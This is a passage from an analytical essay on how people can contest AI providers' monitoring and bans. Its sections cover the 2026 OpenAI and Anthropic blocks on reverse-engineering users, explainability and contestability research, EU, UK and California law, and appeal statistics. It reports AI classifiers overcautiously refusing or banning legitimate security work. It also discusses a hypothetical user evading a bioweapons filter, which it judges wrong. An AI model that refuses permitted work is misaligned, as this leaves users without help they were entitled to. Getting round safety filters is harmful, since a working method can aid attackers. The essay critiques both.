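Leaving a service deceives nobody, so it needs much less justification. Some security researchers left a service during a dispute in October and November 2026 over reverse engineering, which means taking finished software apart to learn how it works. A tool called Reverse Engineer Anything had made reverse engineering easier by working with two AI coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. Koebler (2026) reports in *'Reverse Engineer Anything'* that people used the tool to revive gadgets that manufacturers had abandoned and to put new operating systems on their televisions. Then users began reporting refusals, warnings and bans.

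Most of what is known about the bans comes from users. VPNLab.io's *Codex and Claude users hit blocks on reverse engineering* (2026) dates the first claim to 12 October, when someone said OpenAI had banned a four-year-old account after its owner tried the tool. In the best-known case, a security researcher who posts as log4j reported losing an OpenAI account and about $500. The report came on 23 October, about two days after log4j published an analysis of a Samsung television. The researcher claimed to have used OpenAI only to reverse engineer software locally, and never to find or exploit vulnerabilities.

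According to CafeF's *Chuyên gia bảo mật bị OpenAI khóa tài khoản "oan"* (2026), OpenAI's email gave "Cyber Abuse" as the reason for the ban and included an appeal button. OpenAI has not confirmed which activity led to the ban, so the link to the television is an inference. One user said that OpenAI sent a template rejection of an appeal in under an hour, while another said that it restored an account about 20 minutes after repeated appeals. On OpenAI's developer forum, sergeykomlev reported in *Improving transparency around automated Cyber Abuse enforcement* that the company had simply upheld its decision.

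Tarun Gogineni, an OpenAI engineer, replied to the complaints on X on 26 October. He called the blocks "mostly accidental", blamed "difficult decision boundaries", wrote that "there is no prohibition against reverse engineering with codex" and said a fix was coming. On 3 November log4j posted a screenshot of an email in which OpenAI apologised for wrongly deactivating the account and restored it. 凤凰网's *禁令解封！拆自家电视被封号，11天后OpenAI低头道歉，Anthropic不听* (2026) presents this as official approval of reverse engineering, but acknowledges that the email mentions neither reverse engineering nor a change of policy.

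The bans also fit poorly with what OpenAI had published about an earlier model. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explains that its classifiers sent suspicious requests to a less capable model, and that OpenAI planned to replace most account-level checks with checks on individual requests. A mistaken request-level check would have denied log4j an answer but left its account open.

Anthropic's documented response is closer to that plan. *Coding-Agenten bremsen Reverse Engineering aus* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Claude Code typically switches to an older model, Opus 4.8, when a classifier flags a cybersecurity request to Anthropic's newest models. Anthropic's documentation describes this as expected routing, "not an account flag". Users still complained of false positives, including one who was analysing a network driver for his own 3D printer. Both companies offer verification programmes for security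 work, but neither guarantees admission.

Koebler argues that AI companies are protecting other large companies from customers who want control of their devices. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Anthropic AI Tools Restrict Users Trying to Remove Surveillance Ads* finds no evidence that removing advertisements or tracking triggered the restrictions. Gogineni's explanation is more plausible, because taking apart your own television can look much like preparing an attack on someone else's. This helps explain the blocks, but blocking users without giving reasons is still unfair.

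Some researchers are moving to open-weight models on their own computers. Matt Brown, who tests device security, is buying hardware because he finds that the large companies change their rules unpredictably, according to VPNLab.io. GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, has already helped him find undocumented Bluetooth commands in his propane tank's gas monitor. Log4j had begun buying machines before the ban and bought three more afterwards.

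Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, had made a similar move in July while investigating an intrusion carried out by AI agents. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff wanted a model to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, but commercial providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The staff instead ran GLM-5.2 on the company's own machines, which also kept stolen credentials from leaving its systems.

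Brown and Hugging Face were both entitled to carry out their investigations, so leaving seems easy to justify. Hugging Face left for this task but also told the providers about the problem, which gave them a chance to fix the filter for others. It stressed that it was not arguing against safeguards.

### The user and the weapons filter

Suppose a biology student asks a chatbot a harmless question about a pathogen, and a bioweapons filter blocks it. She finds a way around the filter and gets her answer.

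Refusing her an answer doesn't deny her a basic liberty, so Rawls's first condition isn't met. She also has other options. According to an OpenAI help page, some biological and cybersecurity requests need additional safety checks, and users can retry with a less capable model. She could also report the mistake or ask her supervisor.

The student is as innocent as the picker, but evading this filter puts strangers at risk. A method that works for her could work for someone planning an attack, especially if she shares it. Suppose, to use invented figures, that one in a million successful evasions led to an attack that killed 10,000 people. That would be an average of one death for every 100 evasions, so even a tiny risk of an attack can outweigh saving each student an afternoon. Evasion can also lead the provider to tighten the filter, as in strategic classification, so that honest users who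 never evaded it get blocked more often.

Her certainty that she is harmless doesn't help much, because the provider can't verify it and a dangerous person could claim the same. The picker's evasion, by contrast, mainly affects the company that chose the rule and could change it. Even *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, a DeepLearning.AI article that criticises what happened to Hugging Face, accepts that models should refuse clearly criminal requests.

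Switching to an open-weight model wouldn't automatically make such a request acceptable either. The student would no longer be deceiving anyone, but a would-be attacker could switch too. Leaving was easy to justify for Brown because of what he was doing with the model, but it would be wrong to leave in order to build a weapon.

### Leaving as a check on providers

Customers can discipline a provider by leaving, because that costs it money. If 500 researchers cancel $200 monthly subscriptions, the provider loses $100,000 a month and has a reason to improve its filter. But a large provider may not notice the loss, and it can't tell from a cancellation alone what went wrong. Log4j complained publicly while preparing to leave, and other users warned that the bans would drive customers away, so it is hard to know whether the complaints or the prospect of losing customers did more to get the account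 back.

When researchers leave quietly, the provider loses the people best able to recognise its filter's false positives, as Hirschman feared. The filter may then stay as it is, and less expert users will keep triggering it without knowing whether they did anything wrong.

Moving to a local model also ends the provider's monitoring. That protects Brown's privacy, but it also lets a criminal who runs the same model at home escape scrutiny. This matters less if hosted models are much more capable, because their filters still keep something valuable from attackers. As open-weight models catch up, the filters protect less but inconvenience honest users just as much. Cornelißen adds that licences and copyright still determine what people may take apart, even when they run a model locally.

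Few people can afford this kind of exit. According to CafeF, log4j thinks buying enough hardware makes sense only for people with $50,000 to $100,000 to spare. A commenter on Hugging Face's disclosure claims four small machines are enough to analyse an attack and don't cost a fortune, but running them still takes skill. Log4j's television cost $3,000, and most owners who want to know what such a television sends to its manufacturer won't spend more than sixteen times its price on computers. They still need the provider to fix its filter.

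## Whether people are in a position to contest

Most people who object to a provider's filter or an employer's scores can't simply leave, so they depend on being able to complain. A right to complain is useful only to someone in a position to use it, which takes eight conditions:

1. *Knowing about the monitoring.* An employee who has no idea that her company records her chatbot use can't object to the recording.
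2. *Knowing about the decision.* A job applicant who hears nothing may assume that a better candidate got the post, when in fact software rejected her within seconds.
3. *Reasons and evidence.* Reasons tell her what to dispute. Evidence lets her show that it is wrong.
4. *Standing.* The institution has to accept that she is entitled to complain. The students at Tumbler Ridge had the most to lose from OpenAI's decision not to call the police, but no procedure gave them a part in it.
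5. *A channel.* There must be somewhere to send the complaint, and somebody there who has to deal with it.
6. *The means to use it.* Complaining takes time, a command of the language and sometimes a lawyer.
7. *Safety from retaliation.* A warehouse picker who expects to lose her job for complaining will probably keep quiet.
8. *An independent reviewer who can grant a remedy.* A reviewer who answers to the original decision-maker has a reason to defend the decision, and one without the power to reverse it can only sympathise.

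If someone doesn't meet one of the eight conditions for contesting monitoring or oversight, other people can sometimes make up for it, as when a union pays for an expert. If nobody does, meeting the other seven may not help.

### Understanding a decision without being able to challenge it

Lawmakers and researchers have focused mostly on giving people reasons for decisions, but reasons aren't enough. In an invented example, a bank's model rejects a loan applicant who earns $40,000 a year. The bank explains that her debts of $18,000 are too high for her income, and that it would have approved her if she owed less than $16,000. She understands the explanation, but $4,000 of the debt belongs to another woman with the same name, and the bank's letter doesn't list the debts it counted.

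Her true debts are $14,000, so she should have got the loan. The letter instead offers her recourse by encouraging her to pay off a little over $2,000, which assumes the decision was correct. If she does, she will get her loan next time, but the false record will stay in her file.

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, put the difference in formal terms. The bank wants to know *y*, which is 1 if the applicant would repay and 0 if she wouldn't. It can't observe *y*, so it relies on her features *x*, such as income and debts. Let *p(x)* be the true probability that someone with those features repays, and let *τ* be the probability that the bank requires applicants to exceed. A decision can then be right or wrong by two standards:

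- It is *normatively correct* if it matches *y*, so that the bank lends to people who would repay and to nobody else.
- It is *epistemically correct* if the bank lends exactly when *p(x)* is greater than *τ*. This is the best it can do with those features, though some of the people it approves will still default.

The bank's actual decision depends on the model's estimate of *p*, applied to the features on file, and both the estimate and the file can be wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues call a decision contestable when it departs from either standard. These are the bank's own standards, so a bank that takes them seriously should reverse such a decision once it sees proof of the departure.

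The usual tools of explainable AI, the field that tries to show how models reach their outputs, don't provide that proof. Freiesleben and colleagues examined three of them:

- *Counterfactual explanations* give a similar case that would have had a different result, like the bank's figure of $16,000.
- *LIME* estimates whether each feature pushed the result up or down for people like the applicant.
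- *Anchors* identify a set of features that was enough to settle the result in nearly all similar cases.

Suppose a bank rejects a woman's request for a $10,000 loan, and LIME, a method for explaining a model's decisions, indicates that asking for more would have improved her chances. That seems absurd, and it may well reveal a mistake in the model. But the mistake could affect people who ask for $12,000 and not her. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that even when a person's intuition is right, a conflict between it and such an explanation shows only that the model goes wrong somewhere near that person's case. Most models go wrong somewhere, so the bank can admit this and still reject her.

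They propose three kinds of evidence that bear on her own case. The simplest is an *incorrect feature value*, such as the other woman's debt. To use it, she needs to see her data and check whether the model's result changes when she enters the corrected figure.

*Overruling evidence* is information the model did not use, such as a loan applicant's signed contract for a better-paid job. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that a decision-maker who uses extra evidence optimally will on average make no more mistakes than without it. In practice, the bank has no model that includes the contract, so the applicant has to persuade a person that it matters.

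*Predictive multiplicity* occurs when equally good models disagree about the same person. Suppose a bank trains 100 equally good models that differ only in choices such as the random starting point, and 70 reject an applicant while 30 approve her. Whichever answer her features warrant, at least 30 of the models are wrong about her, so if the bank picked its model at random from the 100, it had at least a 30 per cent chance of picking a wrong one.

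Freiesleben and colleagues think this can justify reversing the decision. It seems a better reason to review it, since most of the models still reach the bank's decision. Multiplicity also can't reveal a mistake that all the models share. If all 100 count the other woman's debt against the applicant, they may all reject her.

Their account works best when both sides want the same thing, and they say adversarial cases leave many questions open. A bank wants to find borrowers who will repay, so it gains from an applicant's evidence. A provider that has banned someone for planning violence has to be more suspicious of the evidence it receives. A novelist can send her draft chapters to show that she was writing fiction, but a stalker can make the same claim with chapters a chatbot wrote in an afternoon.

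### The case for evidentiary rights

In *Beyond Explanation*, Stewart (2026) argues for a legal right to such evidence. He lists five ways contestation fails: people may get no explanation, get one they can't check, have evidence but nowhere to take it, have an appeal but no standard for deciding it, or win and find that nobody corrects the record. He thinks most regulation deals only with the first.

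One study collected 168 legal disputes over algorithmic decisions from 2012 to 2025, in areas including jobs, housing and benefits. Claimants with at least some access to evidence succeeded in 101 of the 109 cases that had ended. Those without access succeeded in 1 of 11. When claimants had access, the quality of the organisation's explanation made almost no difference to the outcome. In four cases, claimants had a detailed explanation but no access to evidence, and all four failed.

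These numbers are weaker evidence than they look. Stewart coded every case himself, and his tables disagree about whether 11 or 13 of the cases without access had ended. Lawyers tend to turn down cases they can't prove. Stewart also counted claimants as having partial access if they could make a specific, testable claim about the system, which people with strong cases are more likely to be able to do. He accepts that his data don't show that access causes success. His main argument is that it is unfair for a claim to fail because the claimant never saw any evidence, rather than because the evidence is against it.

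His remedy is *counterfactual interrogation*. Someone who receives an adverse decision could ask within 30 days to test the version of the model that made it. She would submit up to 50 altered versions of her case and see how the result changes, without seeing the model's inner workings. In his example, hiring software gives Maria, who is 58, a score of 0.42, below the pass mark of 0.60. Changing her graduation year from 1991 to 2011 raises the score to 0.71. The employer would then have to justify the difference, though it wouldn't have to hire her.

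A job applicant once tested her rejection without any special right to do so. According to the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's complaint, the tutoring company iTutorGroup rejected her, then offered her an interview when she reapplied with a later date of birth and otherwise identical details. The company settled for $365,000 in 2023. She could run the test because the website let her apply twice. A banned chatbot user usually can't test a ban this way, because opening a second account is itself a violation.

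An obvious objection is that such tests teach people how to evade the rule. Stewart replies that 50 queries are too few to map a complex model. His reply is plausible for one job applicant, but less so for a group that pools its queries, or for a stalker who only wants to know which words to avoid. He would limit the tests for content moderation or have a representative run them, and would require a licensed representative for fraud detection. Firms could also cheat by giving fairer results in test mode than in real use. Stewart compares this to car makers cheating on emissions tests, and wants regulators to run unannounced tests.

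### What the law provides in December 2026

The table shows whether five sets of rules meet the eight conditions. It includes neighbouring provisions where the named articles depend on them. GDPR is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, and the UK column refers to the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. California's rules are the privacy regulator's regulations on automated decision-making technology.

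| | GDPR, Articles 21 and 22 | Digital Services Act, Articles 17, 20 and 21 | AI Act, Articles 26, 85 and 86 | UK Act | California |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In force? | Yes | Yes | In practice only Article 85 | Yes | From 1 January 2027 for systems already in use |
| Knowing about the monitoring | Through other articles | Through the terms of service | Yes (26) | Through other articles | Yes |
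| Knowing about the decision | Not expressly | Yes (17) | Partly (26) | Yes | On request |
| Reasons and evidence | Reasons and one's own data | Reasons (17) | Reasons (86) | Reasons and one's own data | The system's logic, on request |
| Standing | The person the data describe | Users, and people who report illegal content | Anyone (85); the person affected (86) | The person the data describe | Residents, including workers |
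| A channel | The firm | The platform (20) | A regulator (85) | The firm | The firm |
| The means to use it | Free; a non-profit can help | Free or cheap; a non-profit can help | Little help | Free; a non-profit can help | An agent can act |
| Safety from retaliation | No express rule | No express rule | For workers who report breaches | No express rule | Yes |
| Independent reviewer with a remedy | A regulator or court, after the firm | An outside body that can't bind the platform (21) | A regulator, which doesn't rehear the decision | A regulator or court, after the firm | No, only a reviewer inside the firm |

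None of these laws clearly gives people the right to test a model. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR may already do so, because a right to contest means little without evidence. Stewart thinks Article 22 gives people only explanations in practice, though regulators could reinterpret it. The EU's Court of Justice strengthened the right to an explanation in February 2025, when it held in *Dun & Bradstreet* that people can learn the procedure and principles a company actually applied to their data. That would help the loan applicant find the other woman's debt, but it wouldn't let the applicant run the model again.

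Article 21 is the GDPR provision that most directly lets people contest monitoring itself. If a firm processes someone's data on the basis of its own "legitimate interests", she can object on grounds relating to her situation, and the firm must stop unless it has compelling grounds that override hers. A ChatGPT user would probably lose an objection to scanning for murder threats, but might win one against a less important use of her conversations.

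Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions made solely by automated means that have legal or similarly significant effects. When such a decision is permitted on the basis of a contract or consent, the person affected can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the result. In the 2023 *SCHUFA* case, the EU Court of Justice held that a credit score can be such a decision if the lender relies heavily on it. But a decision falls outside Article 22 if a person genuinely reviews the case before it is made. OpenAI says only that its staff "may review" flagged content, so a banned user may not know whether Article 22 covers her case.

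The UK replaced its version of Article 22 on 5 February 2026. Firms may now automate significant decisions in more circumstances, but they must tell people about those decisions and let them respond, reach a human and contest the result. Since June, organisations must also have a procedure for data protection complaints and acknowledge each one within 30 days.

Some protections in the EU's AI Act do not apply yet. Article 26 will require organisations to tell people when they use a high-risk AI system to make or support decisions about them, and employers to tell workers and their representatives before using one at work. Article 86 adds a right to an explanation of the system's role in the decision. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026. It postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according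 to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

The postponement covers Article 26. Article 86 is in a different chapter, which has applied since August, but it depends on the postponed rules that define high-risk systems, so people probably cannot use it yet. Article 85, which lets anyone complain to a regulator about a breach of the Act, is in force. But a rejected applicant who complains about a hiring system will struggle to identify a duty that the employer has already broken.

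California's rules cover significant decisions about finance, housing, education, employment and healthcare. From January, businesses already using automated systems for these decisions must give notice beforehand, explain the logic on request and generally let people opt out. A business doesn't have to offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human with the authority to overturn the decision. The rules don't cover the closing of a chatbot account. Employed couriers have stronger rights in countries that have implemented the Platform Work Directive.

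### What a banned ChatGPT user gains from the EU's designation

The Digital Services Act seems to give banned users in Europe their best chance of contesting a ban, especially since 31 August 2026, when the European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine". The threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A “Very Large Online Search Engine” In The EU* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's search function had about 159.1 million in the six months to March, and OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* puts the figure for the six months to September at about 185.6 million.

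ChatGPT's designation under the Digital Services Act requires OpenAI to assess and reduce the risks its service creates for society, undergo a yearly independent audit, and share data with regulators and approved researchers. It gives banned users no new way to appeal. According to the European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* (2026), OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the new requirements.

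Articles 20 and 21, on internal complaints and outside dispute settlement, cover "online platforms", which the Act defines as services that store information at a user's request and make it available to the public. But ChatGPT is designated as a search engine. Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as 'very large online search engine' in the EU* quotes the Commission calling it a "hybrid service", but only to explain why a chatbot that searches the web counts as a search engine.

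Whether a banned user can rely on these articles therefore depends on what she was doing with ChatGPT. *Between search and platform* (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026), written before the designation, argues that ChatGPT is an online platform because of its public custom GPTs, versions of the chatbot that subscribers build and can offer to everyone. Private conversations don't make it one because the public can't see them. Conversations shared by link don't either, because ChatGPT has no public directory where others could find them.

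A user who loses her account over a public custom GPT has a good claim to file an internal complaint and to use outside dispute settlement, but a user banned over a private conversation probably does not.

She may still be entitled to reasons under Article 17, which covers all hosting services, meaning services that store information at users' request. Lorente and Gardhouse think ChatGPT qualifies, since users expect to find their old conversations when they return. They acknowledge the opposing view that a chatbot does more than host because it produces most of the text itself. If Lorente and Gardhouse are right, OpenAI generally has to explain a ban based on what she wrote, although on its moderation page it says only that it "may" notify users.

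OpenAI has not clarified this. Its transparency report for 2025 covers ChatGPT, custom GPTs and the developer forum together, and mentions statutory complaints about "certain moderation decisions" without specifying which decisions. Google expressly limits outside dispute settlement to services identified as online platforms and to certain restrictions.

A user banned from ChatGPT could try taking her case to a dispute settlement body. This is free or nearly free, and she can still go to court, according to *How can I dispute a platform decision?*, a guide by the Irish media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán. The body might decline the case if it concludes that ChatGPT doesn't count as a platform for this purpose. Even if she wins, its decision won't bind OpenAI.

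ChatGPT's DSA designation could help banned users indirectly. OpenAI will have to assess risks to fundamental rights, which could include wrongly closing the accounts of journalists or lawyers. Approved researchers could request data on such mistakes. But Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) point out in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the designation concerns search, and that it is unsettled whether the duties extend to the chat function as a "related system". The assessment might therefore not cover bans over private conversations.

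### Users who tried to join a lawsuit

Sometimes a court orders the monitoring, and the people whose data it affects have no standing. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI in New York for copyright infringement. They wanted ChatGPT's outputs as evidence, and suspected that people who used it to get around paywalls were especially likely to delete their conversations. On 13 May 2025 the magistrate judge, Ona Wang, ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. The order covered conversations that users had deleted and ones that OpenAI had promised to erase.

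Two users then asked to intervene. One filed on behalf of his company, and Wang rejected his request because a company needs a lawyer to appear in federal court. The other, Aidan Hunt, represented himself. He said he had learned only from an online forum that OpenAI was keeping chats he thought he had deleted. He argued that the order violated users' constitutional rights to privacy and due process and amounted to a nationwide surveillance programme.

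Wang refused him in June. She considered his privacy questions collateral to the copyright dispute and likely to delay it. She also rejected the comparison with surveillance, reasoning that a private company was keeping existing data for the limited purposes of a lawsuit and that courts are not law enforcement agencies.

Her concern about delay has some merit, since a court couldn't hear all of ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users. But it could have heard one representative, such as a lawyer appointed to argue for users' privacy. Instead, OpenAI made that argument. It shared the users' interest in deletion, but as a defendant it also had its own reasons to keep the logs from the publishers. Users had no say in how OpenAI represented them or in what it might trade away.

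Later that month, the district judge, Sidney Stein, also rejected OpenAI's own objection and upheld the order. In October Wang approved an agreement between OpenAI and the publishers that ended, as of 26 September, the general duty to preserve new chats. OpenAI still had to keep what it had already saved and data from certain accounts the publishers had flagged. The order therefore ended because the parties no longer needed it, not because users had objected.

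In the copyright lawsuit that news publishers brought against OpenAI, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company to give the publishers a sample of 20 million chats with identifying details removed. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in January 2026. The users whose chats were included couldn't check whether the removal had worked.

### What consumers and large customers can negotiate

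OpenAI said the preservation order covered the free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT, but not ChatGPT Enterprise or the version for universities. The order also didn't affect business customers with a "zero data retention" agreement, under which OpenAI doesn't store what they send through its programming interface. These customers didn't need standing to contest the order in New York, because their contracts had already ensured that there were no stored conversations to preserve.

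An individual subscriber can't negotiate such a contract. She can opt out of having her chats used for training, delete conversations or start temporary ones, but the order overrode deletion. Small firms on the Team plan were in the same position, so bargaining power mattered rather than whether the customer was a business.

Consumers' options after a ban depend on where they live. OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use*, which cover residents of the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, allow it to close an account if it determines, "acting reasonably and objectively", that the user broke the rules or could cause harm. OpenAI must normally make reasonable efforts to warn the user first so that she can export her data. She can appeal through customer support and, if that fails, go to her local courts. The terms also refer EU consumers to the European Commission's online dispute resolution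 platform, which closed in July 2025.

OpenAI aims to review complaints and appeals from British users within 10 business days, though complex ones may take longer. Under its general procedure, *Informal Dispute Resolutions*, the two sides have 60 days to settle. Either can then start arbitration, a private process that takes the place of a court. Users can opt out of mandatory arbitration, but someone who has never had a dispute with a chatbot company has little reason to think of doing so.

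Freelancers may not fit either of the two groups. Under OpenAI's European terms, anyone using the consumer service for business has to bring claims in San Francisco. OpenAI also excludes liability for lost profits and caps other liability at the greater of $100 or the previous 12 months' fees, as far as the law allows. A translator who pays $20 a month and loses a $5,000 contract because of a mistaken ban could therefore recover at most $240, and probably nothing for the contract.

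An employer's bargaining power doesn't necessarily help its employees. If an employee opens an account with a work email address, OpenAI may transfer it to the employer's business account after giving notice. The employer's administrator can then read the content and restrict or remove the employee's access. Even if the employer has negotiated strong protections against OpenAI, an employee who objects to what the administrator does has to take it up with the employer.

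### Finding out whom to address

People may also struggle to find out who is responsible. Balayn, Pi and colleagues (2024) call this the "many hands problem" in *From Stem to Stern*, a research workshop proposal. Several organisations contribute to an AI system, so it is unclear whom a person should challenge and who has to respond.

Suppose an employer buys hiring software from a supplier that built it on another company's language model. The software rejects an applicant because it misreads a gap in her CV from when she was caring for her father. The employer says, correctly, that the score came from the supplier. The supplier says, also correctly, that the employer chose the pass mark. The model company has never heard of her. The employer could invite her to an interview right away, but only the supplier can change how the software treats gaps, and it may need the model company's help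 to do that.

Something similar happened to Mary Louis, who applied for a flat in Massachusetts in 2021. The building's management company rejected her because of a score from SafeRent, a tenant-screening firm, and she got no explanation of the score. She sent a landlord's reference showing that she had paid her rent on time for many years, which is the sort of overruling evidence that Freiesleben and colleagues have in mind. The management company answered that it didn't accept appeals and couldn't override the result. When she sued, SafeRent argued that landlords made the decisions, but in 2023 a federal judge allowed claims against it to go ahead.

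European law generally puts the duty to explain a decision on the organisation that uses the AI system. In hiring, Article 86 of the AI Act would put that duty on the employer, even though it may know little about the model. The *SCHUFA* ruling also makes a company that calculates a score answerable when others rely heavily on that score. But applicants can't contact that company if they don't know it was involved.

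Chatbots create the same difficulty. A school may buy a tutoring app from a firm that pays for access to OpenAI's models. If a pupil's essay about a massacre triggers a misuse filter, the app may stop working for her. She has no contract with OpenAI and may not know that it was involved.

The simplest solution would be to require the organisation that deals with the person to accept her complaint, reverse its own decision where it can, and pass the rest of the complaint to its suppliers. Stewart proposes contracts that bind suppliers to the same duties, so that a firm can't escape them by outsourcing. A large employer could insist on such a contract, but a landlord with six flats probably couldn't unless the law required every screening company to offer one.

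## Whether appeals correct the errors of monitoring

One argument for appeals is that they make monitoring more accurate, as well as protecting the people who bring them. If OpenAI closes a novelist's account over a murder scene and she explains on appeal what the scene was for, OpenAI learns something its classifier could not detect. It can then change the classifier before another novelist loses her account.

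Eder, Russo and colleagues, in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, apply the argument to the outside bodies that settle disputes between social media platforms and their users in the European Union. They suggest that platforms can use decisions against them to adjust their automated thresholds, retrain their moderators and clarify rules they apply inconsistently. They have a stake in this, since some work for User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin, and the others for Tremau, which sells moderation software and advice.

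Eder and colleagues have some evidence that platforms learn from complaints. User Rights begins by sending the user's explanation to the platform and inviting it to reconsider. In 35.8 per cent of completed cases, the platform reversed its decision at that stage. The share was over half at one platform and about 2 per cent at another, so a platform's willingness to reconsider may affect the outcome as much as the user's explanation does. Eder and colleagues give no example of a platform that changed a classifier or a rule as a result.

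### How many errors appeals can reach

Imagine a provider with 100 million users, of whom 1 in 10,000 is a real abuser. Its classifier catches 90 per cent of the abusers and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of everyone else:

| | Real abusers | Everyone else |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 9,000 | About 100,000 |
| Not flagged | 1,000 | About 99.9 million |

The classifier wrongly flags only one innocent user in a thousand, but more than nine in ten of the users it flags are innocent, because innocent users vastly outnumber abusers. Human review before a ban would catch many of these mistakes, but in this simplified example the provider closes every flagged account.

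If 10 per cent of the wrongly banned users appeal and 80 per cent of them win, the provider reinstates 8,000 people, or about 8 per cent of those it wrongly banned, and 92,000 stay banned. Flawless review would raise that share only to 10 per cent, while doubling the number of wrongly banned users who appeal would raise it to 16 per cent. Halving the rate of false flags would prevent 50,000 wrongful bans.

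The information in appeals could therefore do more good than the reinstatements. Suppose 2,000 of the 8,000 successful appeals come from novelists. If novelists appeal and win at the same rates as everyone else, each successful appeal represents 12.5 wrongful bans, so the classifier has banned about 25,000 novelists by mistake. A provider that corrects the fault and reopens those accounts helps about three times as many people as the successful appeals did.

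Some groups of people appeal more often than others. Suppose the classifier wrongly bans 10,000 novelists and 10,000 second-language writers whose phrasing it misreads. A fifth of the novelists appeal, but only a fiftieth of the second-language writers do. If 80 per cent of the appeals in each group succeed, the provider learns of 1,600 mistakes about novelists and 160 about second-language writers. It will probably fix the novelists' problem first, or fix only that one, even though both problems affect the same number of people.

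The overturn rate is also a poor guide to what share of bans are wrong. If half of the 9,000 banned abusers appeal and all of them lose, the provider receives 14,500 appeals and overturns the ban in 55 per cent of them. If every banned abuser files five appeals instead, the overturn rate falls to about 15 per cent. In both cases, 92 per cent of the bans are wrong.

### Anthropic's bans and reversals

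Anthropic has published counts of bans, appeals and reversals for every half-year since July 2024. It reported 1.1 million banned accounts in the second half of 2024 (Anthropic, 2025), a lower number in the first half of 2025 (August report, 2025), a higher number in the second half of 2025 (January report, 2026) and 11.4 million in the first half of 2026 (July update, 2026). The percentages below are calculated from the company's rounded counts.

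| Period | Bans | Appeals | Overturns | Bans appealed | Appeals that succeeded | Bans reversed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3% | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1% | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 10.6% | 0.37% |

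None of the three percentages is an error rate. Critics of the bans can still cite the 356,000 appeals that failed in the latest period, while defenders can cite the 99.6 per cent of bans that stood. ITHome's *报告称 Claude 半年封杀 1140 万个账号，申诉后仅 4.2 万翻案* (2026) treats the figures as proof that Anthropic would rather ban thousands of innocent people than miss one offender. It assumes that most people who appealed were serious users who depended on Claude for their work, but acknowledges that Anthropic hasn't published a breakdown of the reasons for its bans.

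Many banned accounts may not belong to ordinary users, and people who run throwaway accounts can open new ones instead of appealing. PC Gamer's *Anthropic is loudly complaining about other companies using Claude* reports that in February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities. Vedomosti's *Покупатели серого доступа к Claude принесли Anthropic до $2,3 млрд* (2026) describes a market of resellers who constantly look for replacements for blocked accounts.

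If 10 million of the 11.4 million bans were of accounts like these, and nobody appealed those bans, then 28 per cent of the remaining 1.4 million users appealed and 3 per cent got their accounts back. These rates would be very different from those in the table, but Anthropic's totals are consistent with either set.

Other people may have good cases and never appeal. Anthropic's help page, *Safeguards warnings and appeals*, says that banned users must log in to reach the appeal form and that replies are taking longer than normal. ITHome relays an unconfirmed complaint from one user whose appeal page showed no form, only a notice that the account would stay closed. Others may not appeal because they know they broke a rule, for instance by opening an account in a country where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude.

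Anthropic's Safeguards team designs the detection systems, enforces the rules and investigates appeals, so the number of failed appeals doesn't distinguish correct bans from bans upheld because the reviewer was too deferential.

Comparing one half-year with another is also difficult. Bans rose almost eightfold between the last two periods, and the overturn rate tripled. The rate may have risen because Anthropic made more mistakes, because its reviewers became more generous, or because more people with good cases appealed. An appeal decided in one half-year may also concern a ban from the one before. The August 2025 report mentioned only breaches of Anthropic's usage policy, while later reports add breaches of its terms of service and its rules on supported regions, so the later totals may include more kinds of ban.

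### What OpenAI publishes

OpenAI publishes less than Anthropic about bans and appeals. For the first half of 2026, OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 794 government requests for user data, 28 of them emergency requests, and 126,597 reports to the American clearing house for child sexual abuse material. It gives no worldwide total for bans, appeals or reversals, so nobody outside the company can calculate even the same percentages as in Anthropic's table.

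OpenAI publishes its European complaint figures under the Digital Services Act in separate data files. In its cover letter for 2025, OpenAI warns that one piece of content can lead to several recorded actions, and that it files warnings under "suspension". Dividing successful complaints by suspensions could therefore underestimate how often OpenAI reverses actual suspensions. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) states that its figures cover only the features of Claude.ai that fall under the Act.

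At least once, OpenAI reversed a batch of wrongful account suspensions without waiting for everyone to appeal. Pulsetic's *ChatGPT Status · History · Incident #4326* (2026) reproduces a notice from 5 June 2026 in which OpenAI reported that a fault had caused the suspensions. It restored access within about three hours and emailed the users. OpenAI didn't explain in the notice how it found the fault, so complaints may have alerted the company.

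This kind of correction reaches people who never appealed, but individual appeals can interfere with it. In *Banned for no reason, terrible support*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, someone replied to a banned user that the appeal may have gone through before the broader fix, and that the account probably needs an individual review. The person replying dated the event to 5 July, perhaps a slip for June. If this explanation is right, the user missed the broader fix because they appealed too early.

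### The complaints of November 2026

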